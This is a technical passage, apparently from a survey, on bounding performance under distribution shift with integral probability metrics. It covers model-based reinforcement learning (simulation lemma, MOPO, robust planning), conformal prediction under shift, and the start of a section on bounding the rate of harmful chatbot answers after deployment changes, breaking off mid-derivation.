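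Other, newer competitors do no balancing. They train in advance on many simulated studies, then estimate effects in a new dataset without further training. On ten synthetic datasets in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), one such model, CausalPFN, had an average error of 0.557, against 0.854 for TARNet. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) tested three of these models on data based on the job-training study. CausalPFN did nearly as well as a carefully tuned pair of regressions, one for each treatment group, while the other two models recovered only a small fraction of the true average effect.

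## Planning with a learned simulator

Unlike a treatment model, which makes one prediction per patient, an agent that plans makes a chain of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. One way to plan is to learn a simulator from recorded experience, try out strategies in it and use the best one in the real world. The distribution shift is then the difference between the next situations the simulator predicts and those that really follow.

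Suppose a delivery robot is on a mountain path. Its *state* s is its position, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the *discount*. The *value function* V(s) is the average discounted total reward the policy earns starting from s. With γ = 0.99, no value exceeds 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100.

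Q(s,a) is the simulator's distribution of next states after action a in state s, and P(s,a) is the real one. A policy has value function $V_Q$ in the simulator and $V_P$ in the real world. The robot can compute $V_Q$, but its expected return in the real world is $V_P$.

### The simulation lemma

To compare the two, let the robot spend its first k steps in the simulator and all later steps in the real world, and let $W_k$ be its average total reward. $W_0$ is the real value, and $W_k$ approaches the simulated value as k grows. $W_k$ and $W_{k+1}$ differ in a single transition. In both cases the robot has reached some state s and chosen an action a after k simulated steps. It then draws its next state from P(s,a) in one case and from Q(s,a) in the other, and continues in the real world. The difference is

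$$W_{k+1} - W_k = \gamma^{k+1}\, E\big[\,E_{Q(s,a)}[V_P] - E_{P(s,a)}[V_P]\,\big],$$

where the outer average runs over the s and a reached after k simulated steps. The basic inequality, with $V_P$ as the loss, bounds the inner difference by the multiplier of $V_P$ times the IPM. Adding up all the steps gives a factor γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the result is the *simulation lemma*:

$$|V_Q - V_P| \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \rho_F(V_P)\; \overline{d_F}(P,Q).$$

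Here $\overline{d_F}$ is the average IPM between true and predicted next states along the simulated path, with earlier steps weighted more. If each simulated reward is also off by up to ε, the bound grows by ε/(1 − γ).

P and Q can also swap roles. The multiplier then comes from the simulated value function $V_Q$, which the robot can compute, but the average runs over real states, which it has not visited yet. Subramanian and colleagues also use the multiplier of $V_Q$, but they take the largest distance over all states and actions instead of the average.

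For TV, the multiplier is the span of the value function, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). For Wasserstein-1 it is the steepest slope L. So

$$|V_Q - V_P| \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\overline{TV} \qquad\text{and}\qquad |V_Q - V_P| \le \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\overline{W_1}.$$

Suppose the robot's motion is deterministic, the simulator's rewards are exact, and every predicted position is off by 0.001 metres. The true and predicted next states never coincide, so TV is 1 and the first bound is 0.99/0.01² = 9,900, which is uninformative because no value exceeds 100. If the value function changes by at most 10 per metre, the second bound is 99 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.99.

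The lemma compares one policy's value in the simulator with its value in the real environment, but a planner also has to choose the policy. The simulator may overestimate the value of the policy it ranks best by up to the bound, and underestimate the value of the truly best policy by as much. The chosen policy's real value is therefore at most twice the bound below that of the best policy, or 1.98 points out of 100 in the Wasserstein case, provided that the slope limit holds for both policies.

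### A cliff edge

Now the path ends at a cliff. The robot earns 1 per step on the path and nothing after it falls. It stands 0.0005 metres from the edge, and its policy is to stay put. The simulator predicts that the robot will not move, but in reality the ground slips and carries it 0.001 metres forward. Its simulated value is 100, but its real value is 1 because it earns a single reward before it falls.

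The Wasserstein-1 distance between true and predicted next states is still 0.001, but the gap is 99 instead of 0.99. The guarantee fails because the value function jumps, so its slope is unbounded, as with the step loss on blood markers. Replacing the jump with a ramp one millimetre wide would give a slope of 100,000 and a bound of 9,900, the same as the TV bound.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess in the TV bound to double counting. Imagine a real and a simulated robot that start together. If TV is at most some number η in every state, one can pair their moves so that they separate with probability at most η at each step, and they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − η)^t. Once they have separated, the simulated robot can earn at most 1 more per step. The classical proof charges for a separation at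 every step, as if the two could separate again and again. Counting it once gives

$$|V_Q - V_P| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)},$$

which is 100 − 1 = 99 for η = 1. The cliff example reaches this value exactly, so no better bound in terms of TV is possible there. Lobel and Parr prove that the bound is tight for every η, and that the classical one is its linear approximation near η = 0.

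TV becomes useful when the real environment is noisy. Suppose the robot's position after each move is spread evenly over an interval, and the simulator misplaces that interval by 0.001 metres. The overlap between the two intervals then determines TV.

| Width of the spread | TV | Classical bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spread | 1 | 9,900 | 99 |
| 1 centimetre | 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |
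| 10 centimetres | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1 metre | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |

These bounds hold with or without a cliff, because TV requires no assumption about the value function. But even with a TV of 1%, they allow an error of up to half the largest possible value.

### Smooth worlds

A slope limit on the value function has to come from somewhere. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the world's dynamics and rewards. Let $K_R$ be the steepest slope of the reward, and let K be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states, measured by the Wasserstein-1 distance between their next-state distributions. If γK is below 1, the value function of the best policy has slope at most

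$$\frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K}.$$

With K = 1 and a reward that changes by at most 0.1 per metre, the slope limit is 10, as in the robot example. With K = 1.005 it is about 20. For K of 1.0101 or more there is no limit, so at this discount the guarantee does not cover a world in which small differences grow by 2% per step. For policies that are not optimal, the version by Subramanian and colleagues also requires the policy to change only gradually as the state changes.

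Asadi and colleagues also bound how prediction errors compound. If every one-step prediction is within Δ of the true distribution in Wasserstein-1 distance, the n-step prediction is within Δ(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)), where K is the smaller of the simulator's and the world's stretch factors. This suggests limiting the simulator's stretch factor during training. The corresponding value bound, for a fixed policy and rewards that depend only on the state, is again 0.99 in the robot example.

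*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar bound for randomised policies. For deterministic environments, it states the bound in terms of ordinary prediction error, which is close to what most simulators are already trained to minimise.

Asadi and colleagues tested when the Wasserstein distance is informative about value error. In each of 100,000 trials, they drew a random world with ten states and a random model of it, then compared the distance between the two with the error in value. When each state's reward was random, Wasserstein-1 had no advantage over TV or KL divergence. When the reward was the state's number, so that neighbouring states had similar values, Wasserstein-1 tracked the value error much better.

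They then trained neural simulators for two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, with various limits on the network's weights. Intermediate limits produced the policies that did best in the real task. A tight limit keeps errors from compounding but may prevent the network from fitting the true dynamics.

*How to Fine-tune the Model* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) bounds the change in real performance after a model update by two TV terms, the change in the model and its remaining error, and then minimises the corresponding Wasserstein distances. To justify the switch, it sets TV times the largest possible value equal to Wasserstein-1 times the slope, but in the robot example these products are 100 and 0.01. The method learned from fewer real interactions than competing methods on simulated robots, which supports the Wasserstein objective as a training heuristic,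 but the theorem bounds performance only in terms of TV.

### Penalising doubtful predictions

A learned simulator is most reliable in states like those in its training data, but a planner that searches for high simulated value will find states where the simulator overestimates the value. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded experience, so it cannot check the simulator's predictions against the real environment.

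Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turn the simulation lemma into a remedy. Suppose u(s,a) is an upper bound on the IPM between the true and predicted next states. MOPO replaces the reward r with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a), \qquad \lambda = \gamma c,$$

where c bounds the multiplier of the value function, and then runs any planning algorithm in the simulator. By the simulation lemma, the penalised value of a policy is never more than its real value. Let U(π) be the discounted total of u along the simulated path of a policy π, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised value. Then

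$$V_P(\hat\pi) \ge V_Q(\hat\pi) - \lambda U(\hat\pi) \ge V_Q(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi) \ge V_P(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi)$$

for every π. The chosen policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the simulator is accurate. That should include the policy that produced the data.

Yu and colleagues prefer TV to Wasserstein-1 because the slope assumption is "generally impossible to verify". But the resulting penalty is severe. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, λ is 99, so a TV error of 1% gives a penalty of 0.99, almost the maximum reward for a step.

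In practice nobody can compute u, because it depends on the true dynamics. MOPO trains several neural simulators, each of which outputs a mean and a spread for the next state, and uses the largest spread as the penalty. Yu and colleagues state that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they tune λ by hand. The penalty also applies where the world is random, even if the simulators model it perfectly. More recent accounts, including the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describe u as the disagreement between the simulators. That avoids penalising randomness, but simulators trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the data include no case of the ground slipping at the cliff, they will all predict that the robot stays on the path.

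The next table shows part of the results on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour from simulated walking robots. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. "No penalty" is MBPO, the model-based method that MOPO builds on. BRAC-v learns without a simulator and stays close to the recorded behaviour.

| Robot and data | MOPO | No penalty | Imitating the data | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
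| Hopper, varied data from a whole training run | 67.5 | 49.8 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Half-cheetah, varied data from a whole training run | 53.1 | 47.3 | 38.4 | 45.9 |
| Walker, data from one mediocre policy | 17.8 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 81.3 |
| Hopper, mediocre and expert data | 23.7 | 56.0 | 111.9 | 0.8 |

MOPO beat the unpenalised method in 11 of the 12 settings tested, though scores varied greatly between runs. Trained on recordings of a half-cheetah running, it also learned to jump while running, a task absent from the data, and earned more than twice the best recorded reward. But in the last row it scored far below plain imitation, although the data contained expert behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance from data that include it. So the heuristic penalty often helps, but it does not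 provide the theorem's guarantee of doing about as well as the recorded behaviour.

### Fitting only the values that matter

TV and Wasserstein-1 both require the simulator to predict things that have no effect on reward. Suppose the robot's camera records leaves blowing in the wind. A simulator that always predicts still leaves may be at TV distance 1 from the true dynamics, but if leaves never affect the robot's motion or reward, the values it gives are exactly right. The simulation lemma applies the IPM to one function, $V_P$, so the test class needs to contain only the relevant value functions.

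This idea is called *value-aware model learning*. The planner does not know the true value function, so the method minimises the worst error over a class of candidates. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that if all that is known about the candidates is a limit on their slope, the worst error is the Wasserstein-1 distance times that limit. The method therefore improves on Wasserstein-1 only when more is known about the candidates.

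*Value equivalence* treats two models as the same if they predict the same average next-step value for a chosen set of policies and value functions. A later version, *proper* value equivalence, requires only that a model give each policy its correct value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a class of models too simple to describe the whole environment can then be enough for planning. The best-known system of this kind is the game-playing program MuZero, which is trained to match targets for rewards, values and actions, but not to predict the next position.

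The guarantee covers only the chosen policies. If none of them goes near the cliff, a value-equivalent model may be wrong about the edge, and the guarantee doesn't apply when a planner later considers a shortcut there. But if the value function already reflects the cliff, a value-aware loss counts a one-millimetre error at the edge as an error of up to 100 and ignores most one-millimetre errors elsewhere, which is what the planner needs.

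In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found that commonly used losses, including MuZero's, do not always recover the correct model and value function. For example, a loss can go wrong when it draws one predicted next state and compares its value with that of the observed next state. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability. The correct model's draws miss by 100 half the time, for an average squared error of 5,000. A model that always predicts a state worth 50 gets a lower error of 2,500, although such a state never occurs. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections and find that deterministic models can predict values accurately, but that calibrated stochastic models still have an advantage.

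### Planning for the worst nearby world

MOPO plans in one simulator and subtracts a penalty from the reward. Another approach is to consider every world whose next-state distributions lie within an IPM distance ε of the simulator's, a set called an *IPM ball*, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. If the real world is in the ball, the policy's real value is at least this worst-case value.

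Searching over all distributions in the ball looks impossible, but Husain (2020), in *Distributional Robustness with IPMs and links to Regularization and GANs*, shows that for the average of a single function f it amounts to adding a penalty:

$$\sup_{P:\, d_F(P,Q)\le\varepsilon} E_P[f] = E_Q[f] + \Lambda(f), \qquad \Lambda(f) \le \varepsilon\,\rho_F(f).$$

The upper bound follows from the basic inequality. The multipliers for Wasserstein-1 and MMD are *regularisers*, terms already used in machine learning to favour simple functions, so training with one of them also protects against a set of shifted distributions. For planning, f is minus the value function, and the worst next-state distribution in the ball lowers the average value of the next state by at most ε times the multiplier. Multiplying this bound by γ gives MOPO's penalty with ε = u(s,a).

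The exact penalty Λ can be smaller. Husain splits f into two parts. The penalty on the first part is its maximum minus its average under Q, and the penalty on the second is ε times its multiplier. Λ is the smallest total over all such splits. For f(t) = t + sin 2t, ε = 1 and a normal distribution Q centred at 0, the slope penalty is 3. With the sine wave as the first part and the straight line as the second, each part has a penalty of 1, so Λ is at most 2. Husain also gives a necessary and sufficient condition for Λ to equal the simpler penalty.

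This difference matters at the cliff, where the slope penalty is infinite. Suppose the simulator predicts that a robot will stand still d metres from the edge, and the ball has a Wasserstein-1 radius of 0.001 at every step. In the worst world in the ball, the robot falls over the edge with probability 0.001/d per step, because moving that much probability over a distance d uses up the whole radius. The worst-case value is about 91 at 1 metre from the edge, 50 at 10 centimetres, 9 at 1 centimetre and 1 at half a millimetre. A robust planner would therefore stay away from the edge, whereas the ordinary planner assigned a value of 100 everywhere on the path. But the ball includes worlds with rare, large jumps as well as small slips, so the worst-case value at 10 centimetres is half the ordinary value even if slips never exceed a millimetre.

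Husain's theorem covers a single average, but a plan involves a long chain of them. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the worst case over a chain is intractable in general but computable in polynomial time if the uncertainty set is *rectangular*, meaning that each state can have its worst dynamics regardless of the dynamics in other states. The planner can then apply a one-step worst case repeatedly, as in ordinary planning. Rectangularity adds pessimism, since real dynamics are unlikely to be at their worst in every state at once.

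With a suitable IPM, each step can take little computation even when the state space is large. If each state is described by a list of features, the value function can be approximated by a weighted sum of them. When the test class contains all such sums whose weights have norm at most 1, the multiplier is the norm of the value function's weights, excluding the weight on any constant feature. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the resulting closed formula to train policies that must remain safe when the simulator is wrong. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) includes balls defined by this kind of IPM among its ways to estimate worst-case values.

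*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) applies the penalty to neural networks. It penalises all the weights except the last layer's constant term, and reports much better performance than an earlier robust method, with little computing time. The exact guarantee does not carry over, because the norm of a neural network's weights is no longer the multiplier of the value function in a known test class.

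Planners must also choose the ball's radius. For a Wasserstein ball around N samples, the radius typically shrinks only as N^(−1/d) when d is above 2, because of the slow estimation rate described earlier. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, avoid this by using the losses of the available decisions as the test class. For instance, a retailer choosing stock levels needs only accurate average costs for those levels. The radius then shrinks roughly as 1/√N in any dimension. With 10,000 samples in 10 dimensions, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.4. Their ball is also one-sided, because planners need protection only against distributions that raise the loss.

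They report strong results for stock decisions under erratic demand and for regression with corrupted data. But a retailer can write down the loss of every decision in advance, while the losses of a robot planning many steps ahead are value functions, which depend on the dynamics it is trying to learn.

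## Keeping prediction sets valid when the data change

In *conformal prediction*, unlike in planning, the loss has a simple form that is known in advance. It is 1 if a single number exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The method outputs a set of answers instead of one, and aims to include the right answer at a rate the user picks, such as 90%. The *coverage* is how often the set contains the right answer. If a hospital sets the method up on its own patients, what will the coverage be at the clinic?

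### Score, quantile, set

The hospital needs a trained classifier and n labelled patients whose data were not used to train it. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has three steps.

1. **Score.** For each of the n patients, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis.
2. **Quantile.** Sort these scores and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 999 patients it is the 900th smallest. Call it the threshold q.
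3. **Set.** For a new patient, compute the score of every possible diagnosis and output all those that score at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis to which the classifier assigns a probability of at least 15%. For example, if the classifier gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 30% of bronchitis and 10% of influenza, the set contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

The set contains the true diagnosis exactly when that diagnosis scores at most q. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, their score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it is one of the lowest 900 with probability 90%. This holds even if the classifier is bad, though the sets will be larger. But the 90% is an average over patients. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes sets that always contain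 the true label for familiar kinds of input and never do for an unfamiliar kind, while average coverage stays at 90%.

### What total variation guarantees

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage when the new patient comes from a different population. The rank argument works because swapping the new patient with any of the n others leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. If a swap changes that distribution, coverage falls by at most the average, over the n possible swaps, of the TV between the distributions before and after the swap. For independent patients, a swap alters two entries, so the loss is at most about 2·TV(P,Q).

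Barber and colleagues also allow each calibration patient to have a weight, fixed in advance. Under gradual drift, old data are far from the present distribution in TV, so the weights can shrink with age. On records of Australian electricity use, the unweighted method's coverage fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to 90%.

When all the calibration patients come from Q, the factor of 2 is unnecessary. For any fixed q, "the score is at most q" is an event, so its probability differs between P and Q by at most TV. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, use this form, and so does the proof in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026):

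$$\text{coverage at the clinic} \ge 90\% - TV(P,Q).$$

For the three patient groups with a TV of 0.3, this guarantees 60% coverage. The guarantee can instead use the TV between the two distributions of scores, which is never larger than the TV between the distributions of records. Barber and colleagues note that drift in features the model ignores then has no effect on the guarantee.

### One threshold on one number

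Even the TV between scores asks for too much. Let $F_Q$ and $F_P$ be the cumulative distribution functions of the true diagnosis's score at the hospital and the clinic. Coverage is $F_Q(q)$ in one place and $F_P(q)$ in the other, so

$$|F_Q(q) - F_P(q)| \le \sup_t |F_Q(t) - F_P(t)|.$$

The right-hand side is the Kolmogorov distance, so this is the basic inequality with a multiplier of 1. It holds for every q at once, so it still applies when q comes from a random sample. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (Paul and Kuchibhotla, 2026) proves this version for continuous scores. The guarantee depends only on the distribution of the score, which is a single number however many features a record has.

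Suppose the hospital's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the clinic's are the same except that its software rounds them to the nearest 0.01. The rounded scores take only 101 values, which have probability 0 under the uniform distribution, so TV is 1. The TV lower bound on coverage is then −10%, which is vacuous.

The two cumulative curves, however, never differ by more than 0.005, so coverage is at least 89.5%. Coverage is lowest when the threshold is just below 0.90, because only rounded scores up to 0.89 then fall under it, and these come from original scores below 0.895. A threshold of exactly 0.90 gives 90.5%. With 999 calibration patients, the threshold varies by about 0.009 from one sample to the next, nearly a full rounding step, so the gains and losses in coverage from rounding cancel and coverage averages almost exactly 90%.

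Paul and Kuchibhotla consider the reverse case, in which the calibration scores are fixed on a grid and the test score is uniformly distributed. The TV bound with the factor of 2 allows a coverage loss approaching 200 percentage points. With a slightly higher threshold, their own bound guarantees coverage of at least 90% − 1.5/n.

*A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* (2026) compares patients who have identical records with the whole population. It shows that the largest coverage gap over all levels converges to the Kolmogorov distance as the calibration sample grows, so no smaller distance can guarantee protection at every level.

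### Estimating the gap without labels

The clinic cannot draw the curve $F_P$, because the score of the true diagnosis depends on the diagnosis. Correia and Louizos get around this by using the scores of all possible diagnoses, which the classifier computes anyway. They bound the *total coverage gap* Δ, the average of the gap over all target levels from 0 to 100%:

$$\Delta \le \int p_Q(s)\,|F_Q(s) - F_P(s)|\,ds \le \max_s p_Q(s) \cdot W_1,$$

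where $p_Q$ is the density of the hospital's scores and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two score distributions. The first inequality holds because, as the target level runs from 0 to 100%, the threshold passes through the calibration scores one after another, each for an equal share of the range. In the rounding example both bounds are 0.25 percentage points.

To remove the labels, take each clinic patient's smallest and largest score over all diagnoses. The true score lies between them, so $F_P$ lies between the curve of the smallest scores, $F_{min}$, which is the higher one, and that of the largest, $F_{max}$. One can get from $F_Q$ to $F_P$ by way of either curve. Averaging the two routes cancels the unknown $F_P$ and leaves

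$$\Delta \le \tfrac12 \int p_Q\,\big(|F_Q - F_{max}| + |F_Q - F_{min}| + F_{min} - F_{max}\big)\,ds.$$

The band between the curves can be very wide, so Correia and Louizos also try a second pair of curves, which usually gives a narrower band. For the upper curve, they draw each patient's label from the classifier's probabilities, as if these were correct. For the lower curve, they draw the label uniformly at random, as if the classifier gave no information about it. $F_P$ is not guaranteed to lie between these two curves, but in their data it mostly did.

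The method uses the bound mainly as a training objective. It gives each calibration patient a weight, adjusts the weights by gradient descent to lower the bound for the weighted scores, and then takes the 90% quantile of those scores as the threshold. If the calibration curve already lies inside the band, the bound reduces to the band's average width, which is a poor measure of how close $F_Q$ is to $F_P$, so the support for the method is mostly empirical.

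### Results on corrupted images and camera traps

Correia and Louizos tested the method on a synthetic regression task and two image datasets. ImageNet-C has photographs in 1,000 classes with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, at several severities. iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset from the alignment experiments, has 182 classes. Each run used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled target images. The table gives average coverage against a 90% target, with the average number of classes per prediction set in brackets.

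| Method | New camera traps | Corruption, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 79.6% (24) | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
| Weights from estimated density ratios | 80.3% (26) | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
| Entropy scaling | 95.2% (80) | 96.6% (42) | 93.7% (119) | 86.1% (282) |
| Transport bound, smallest and largest scores | 85.2% (38) | 92.7% (18) | 89.4% (72) | 74.7% (151) |
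| Transport bound, classifier's and random labels | 88.2% (46) | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |
| Calibration on labelled target images | 90.0% (52) | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) |

The transport weights recover most of the lost coverage. Entropy scaling, a heuristic by Kasa and co-authors that enlarges the sets when the classifier is unsure about the target images, did about as well here. But when the researchers also changed how common each class was, its coverage fell to 31.2% at severity 5, while the second transport method stayed at 84.5%. The last row shows that at severity 5, the sets must include a third of all classes to reach 90% coverage, even when the threshold is set with the right labels.

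Labelled calibration data mattered more than unlabelled target data. On the camera traps with the second pair of curves, 30 unlabelled images were enough to cut the total gap from 0.145 to 0.083 with 300 calibration images. With only 30 calibration images, reweighting barely helped however many unlabelled images there were, probably because so few scores cannot be reweighted to approximate a shifted distribution. Correia and Louizos also warn that reweighting can lower coverage when there is little shift. Their bound for one chosen level, such as 90%, was too loose to be very useful.

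### Describing the shift in advance

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, ask the user to state how large a shift to allow. Every score may move by up to ε, and then a share ρ of them may move anywhere. With ε = 0 this is a TV ball. The worst coverage over all such shifts has an exact formula,

$$F_Q(q - \varepsilon) - \rho,$$

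and to restore 90% the user takes the quantile at level 90% + ρ and adds ε. Rounding is the case ε = 0.005 and ρ = 0, so the worst case is 89.5% again, and raising the threshold by 0.005 repairs it. The two parameters have very different costs. A small ε makes the sets slightly larger, but if ρ reaches 10% the threshold has no finite limit and the set must contain every diagnosis.

If the score changes by at most k for each unit an image moves, a limit on how far the images move also limits how far the scores move. In practice the true k gave a loose bound, so Aolaritei and colleagues set it to 2. On digits and photographs with added pixel noise and up to 5% wrong labels, the standard method lost more coverage as the noise and label errors increased, while their method stayed valid. On the camera traps, the best choice of ε and ρ gave 90% coverage with about 7 classes per set. Finding those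 values required target labels, and Aolaritei and colleagues leave automatic estimation to future work. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same adjusted quantile for safe planning.

In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) study regression, using the size of the prediction error as the score. They bound the Kolmogorov distance by the square root of 2C·W₁, as in the opening section, where C is the largest density of the calibration scores. This guarantees only 82.9% coverage in the rounding example, but training can reduce the bound. They split W₁ into a part due to the change in inputs, which density-ratio weights remove, and a part due to the change in the labelling rule, which a penalty during training reduces.

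On six datasets covering aircraft noise, traffic speeds and epidemics, Xu and colleagues' method had an average coverage gap of 3.2%, and its sets were 37% smaller than those of a worst-case method. They were larger than the uncorrected method's, because the penalty makes predictions less accurate. On five of the six datasets, the coverage gap had a higher rank correlation with the Wasserstein-1 distance between scores than with TV. The method assumes that the new data are a mixture of the training sources, so it offers no guarantee for a clinic unlike any of the hospitals in the training data.

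### When the records look the same

Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and for every patient the classifier gives one of them a probability of 90%. At the hospital that diagnosis is right for 95% of patients, so the threshold is 0.1 and every prediction set holds a single diagnosis. The clinic's records look exactly like the hospital's, but there the classifier's preferred diagnosis is right for only 40% of patients. Coverage falls from 95% to 40%, and no calculation on unlabelled records can detect the drop. A set with one diagnosis contains the true one exactly when the classifier is right, so the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation also apply to prediction sets.

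Every method above either assumes this case away or gives no useful answer:

- Density-ratio weights come with a coverage guarantee if the ratio is known and only the inputs change, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) summarises. Here the inputs do not change, so all the weights are equal and the threshold stays at 0.1.
- The smallest and largest scores still bracket the truth, but at a threshold of 0.1 they allow any coverage from 0 to 100%.
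- The classifier's labels and the random labels bracket coverage between 50% and 90%. The clinic's 40% is outside this range, and so is the hospital's 95%, because the classifier is more accurate there than its probabilities imply.
- The Lévy–Prokhorov method would need ρ = 0.55, far beyond the point at which the set must contain both diagnoses.

Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on the clinic's records, using the classifier's predictions as labels. A predicted label always has the lowest score of any label, so the threshold tends to be too low. They counter this by randomising labels where the classifier is uncertain. On three datasets of small images, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. Their guarantee assumes that patients with a given diagnosis have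 similar records at the hospital and the clinic. This is not true in the example, where many of the clinic's patients have records that indicated the opposite diagnosis at the hospital.

A few labels from the clinic remove the need for these assumptions. With nine labelled clinic patients, the largest of their nine scores is a valid 90% threshold whatever the shift, but it is unreliable, because about one such threshold in twenty covers less than 72% of patients. With 100 labelled patients, the coverage varies by about 3 percentage points from one calibration sample to the next. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* instead uses recent target labels to train a second model that finds the inputs on which the old classifier is likely to fail.

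## Rare failures when a language model's output distribution changes

A clinic needs confirmed diagnoses to measure its error, but a company that serves a language model can have a second model judge any answer. The standard for a harmful answer also stays the same when the company changes its system, so this case avoids the unknown change in labels that complicated the earlier ones. It is still hard because the failures are rare.

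Suppose an audit finds that 0.1% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. Engineers may then move the model to a new *inference engine* (the software that runs it), *quantize* it (round its weights to fewer bits), or draw N answers to each request and send only the one that a reward model scores highest. Each of these steps changes the probabilities of the answers. Let Q be the distribution of request-and-answer pairs in the audit and P the distribution after the change, with the same distribution of requests in both.

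If the audited harm rate is 0.1% and the TV between P and Q is 5%, the basic inequality allows a harm rate of 5.1%, 51 times the audited rate. A weaker IPM of 1% still allows 1.1%. To rule out more than a doubling, the distance would have to be at most 0.1%. The bound is this loose because it adds the largest gap over all test functions, and the function with that gap usually has an average far from 0.1%.

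### Bounds that depend on the audited rate

Kulynych and Asoodeh replace the single distance with a curve. Each function f in the test class F gives a point, with its average under Q on the horizontal axis and its average under P on the vertical axis. Together these points form the *achievable region*. Its upper edge is the *integral probability boundary*,

$$g(\alpha) = \sup\{E_P[f] : f \in F,\ E_Q[f] \le \alpha\},$$

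so that $E_P[f] \le g(E_Q[f])$ for every f in F. If F consists of functions with values between 0 and 1 and contains 1 − f whenever it contains f, the lower edge is 1 − g(1 − α).

In the three-group example, the groups' shares change from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 20% and 40%. To find g(α), we assign a total source error of α to the groups where it adds the most target error. Each percentage point of source error adds 4 points of target error in the third group, 1 point in the second and 4/7 of a point in the first. If α is 50%, errors fill the third group (10% of the source, 40% of the target), then the second (20% of each). The remaining 20% goes to the first group and adds 11.4%, for a total of 71.4%. The lower bound is 28.6%, so an average of 0.5 at the source becomes something between 0.29 and 0.71 at the target. Adding and subtracting TV gives the wider range 0.2 to 0.8.

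| Source average | Upper bound from TV | Upper bound from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 35% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 71.4% |
| 90% | no information | 94.3% |

The two bounds agree for source averages between 10% and 30%, where the curve is highest above the diagonal, at a height of 0.3. This height is the TV. In general, an IPM is the greatest height of the boundary curve above the diagonal, either for P relative to Q or for Q relative to P, whichever is larger.

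The same budget argument works when F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1. Let L be the *likelihood ratio* P/Q, the weight that earlier turned the hospital's average loss into the clinic's. Raising f at a point adds L times as much to its average under P as to its average under Q, so for a fixed average under Q, it is best to set f to 1 where L is largest. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. If we read f as a detector that guesses "this answer came from the new system", its average under Q is its false-alarm rate and its average under P is its detection rate. The boundary is therefore the ROC curve of the likelihood-ratio test, which plots the best detection rate for each false-alarm rate. For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means that differ by 1 have a TV of 0.38, but an event with a probability of 0.1% under one has a probability of at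 most 1.8% under the other.

One can also build the curve from straight lines. For any γ ≥ 0,

$$E_P[f] \le \gamma\, E_Q[f] + \sup_A\,[P(A) - \gamma\, Q(A)],$$

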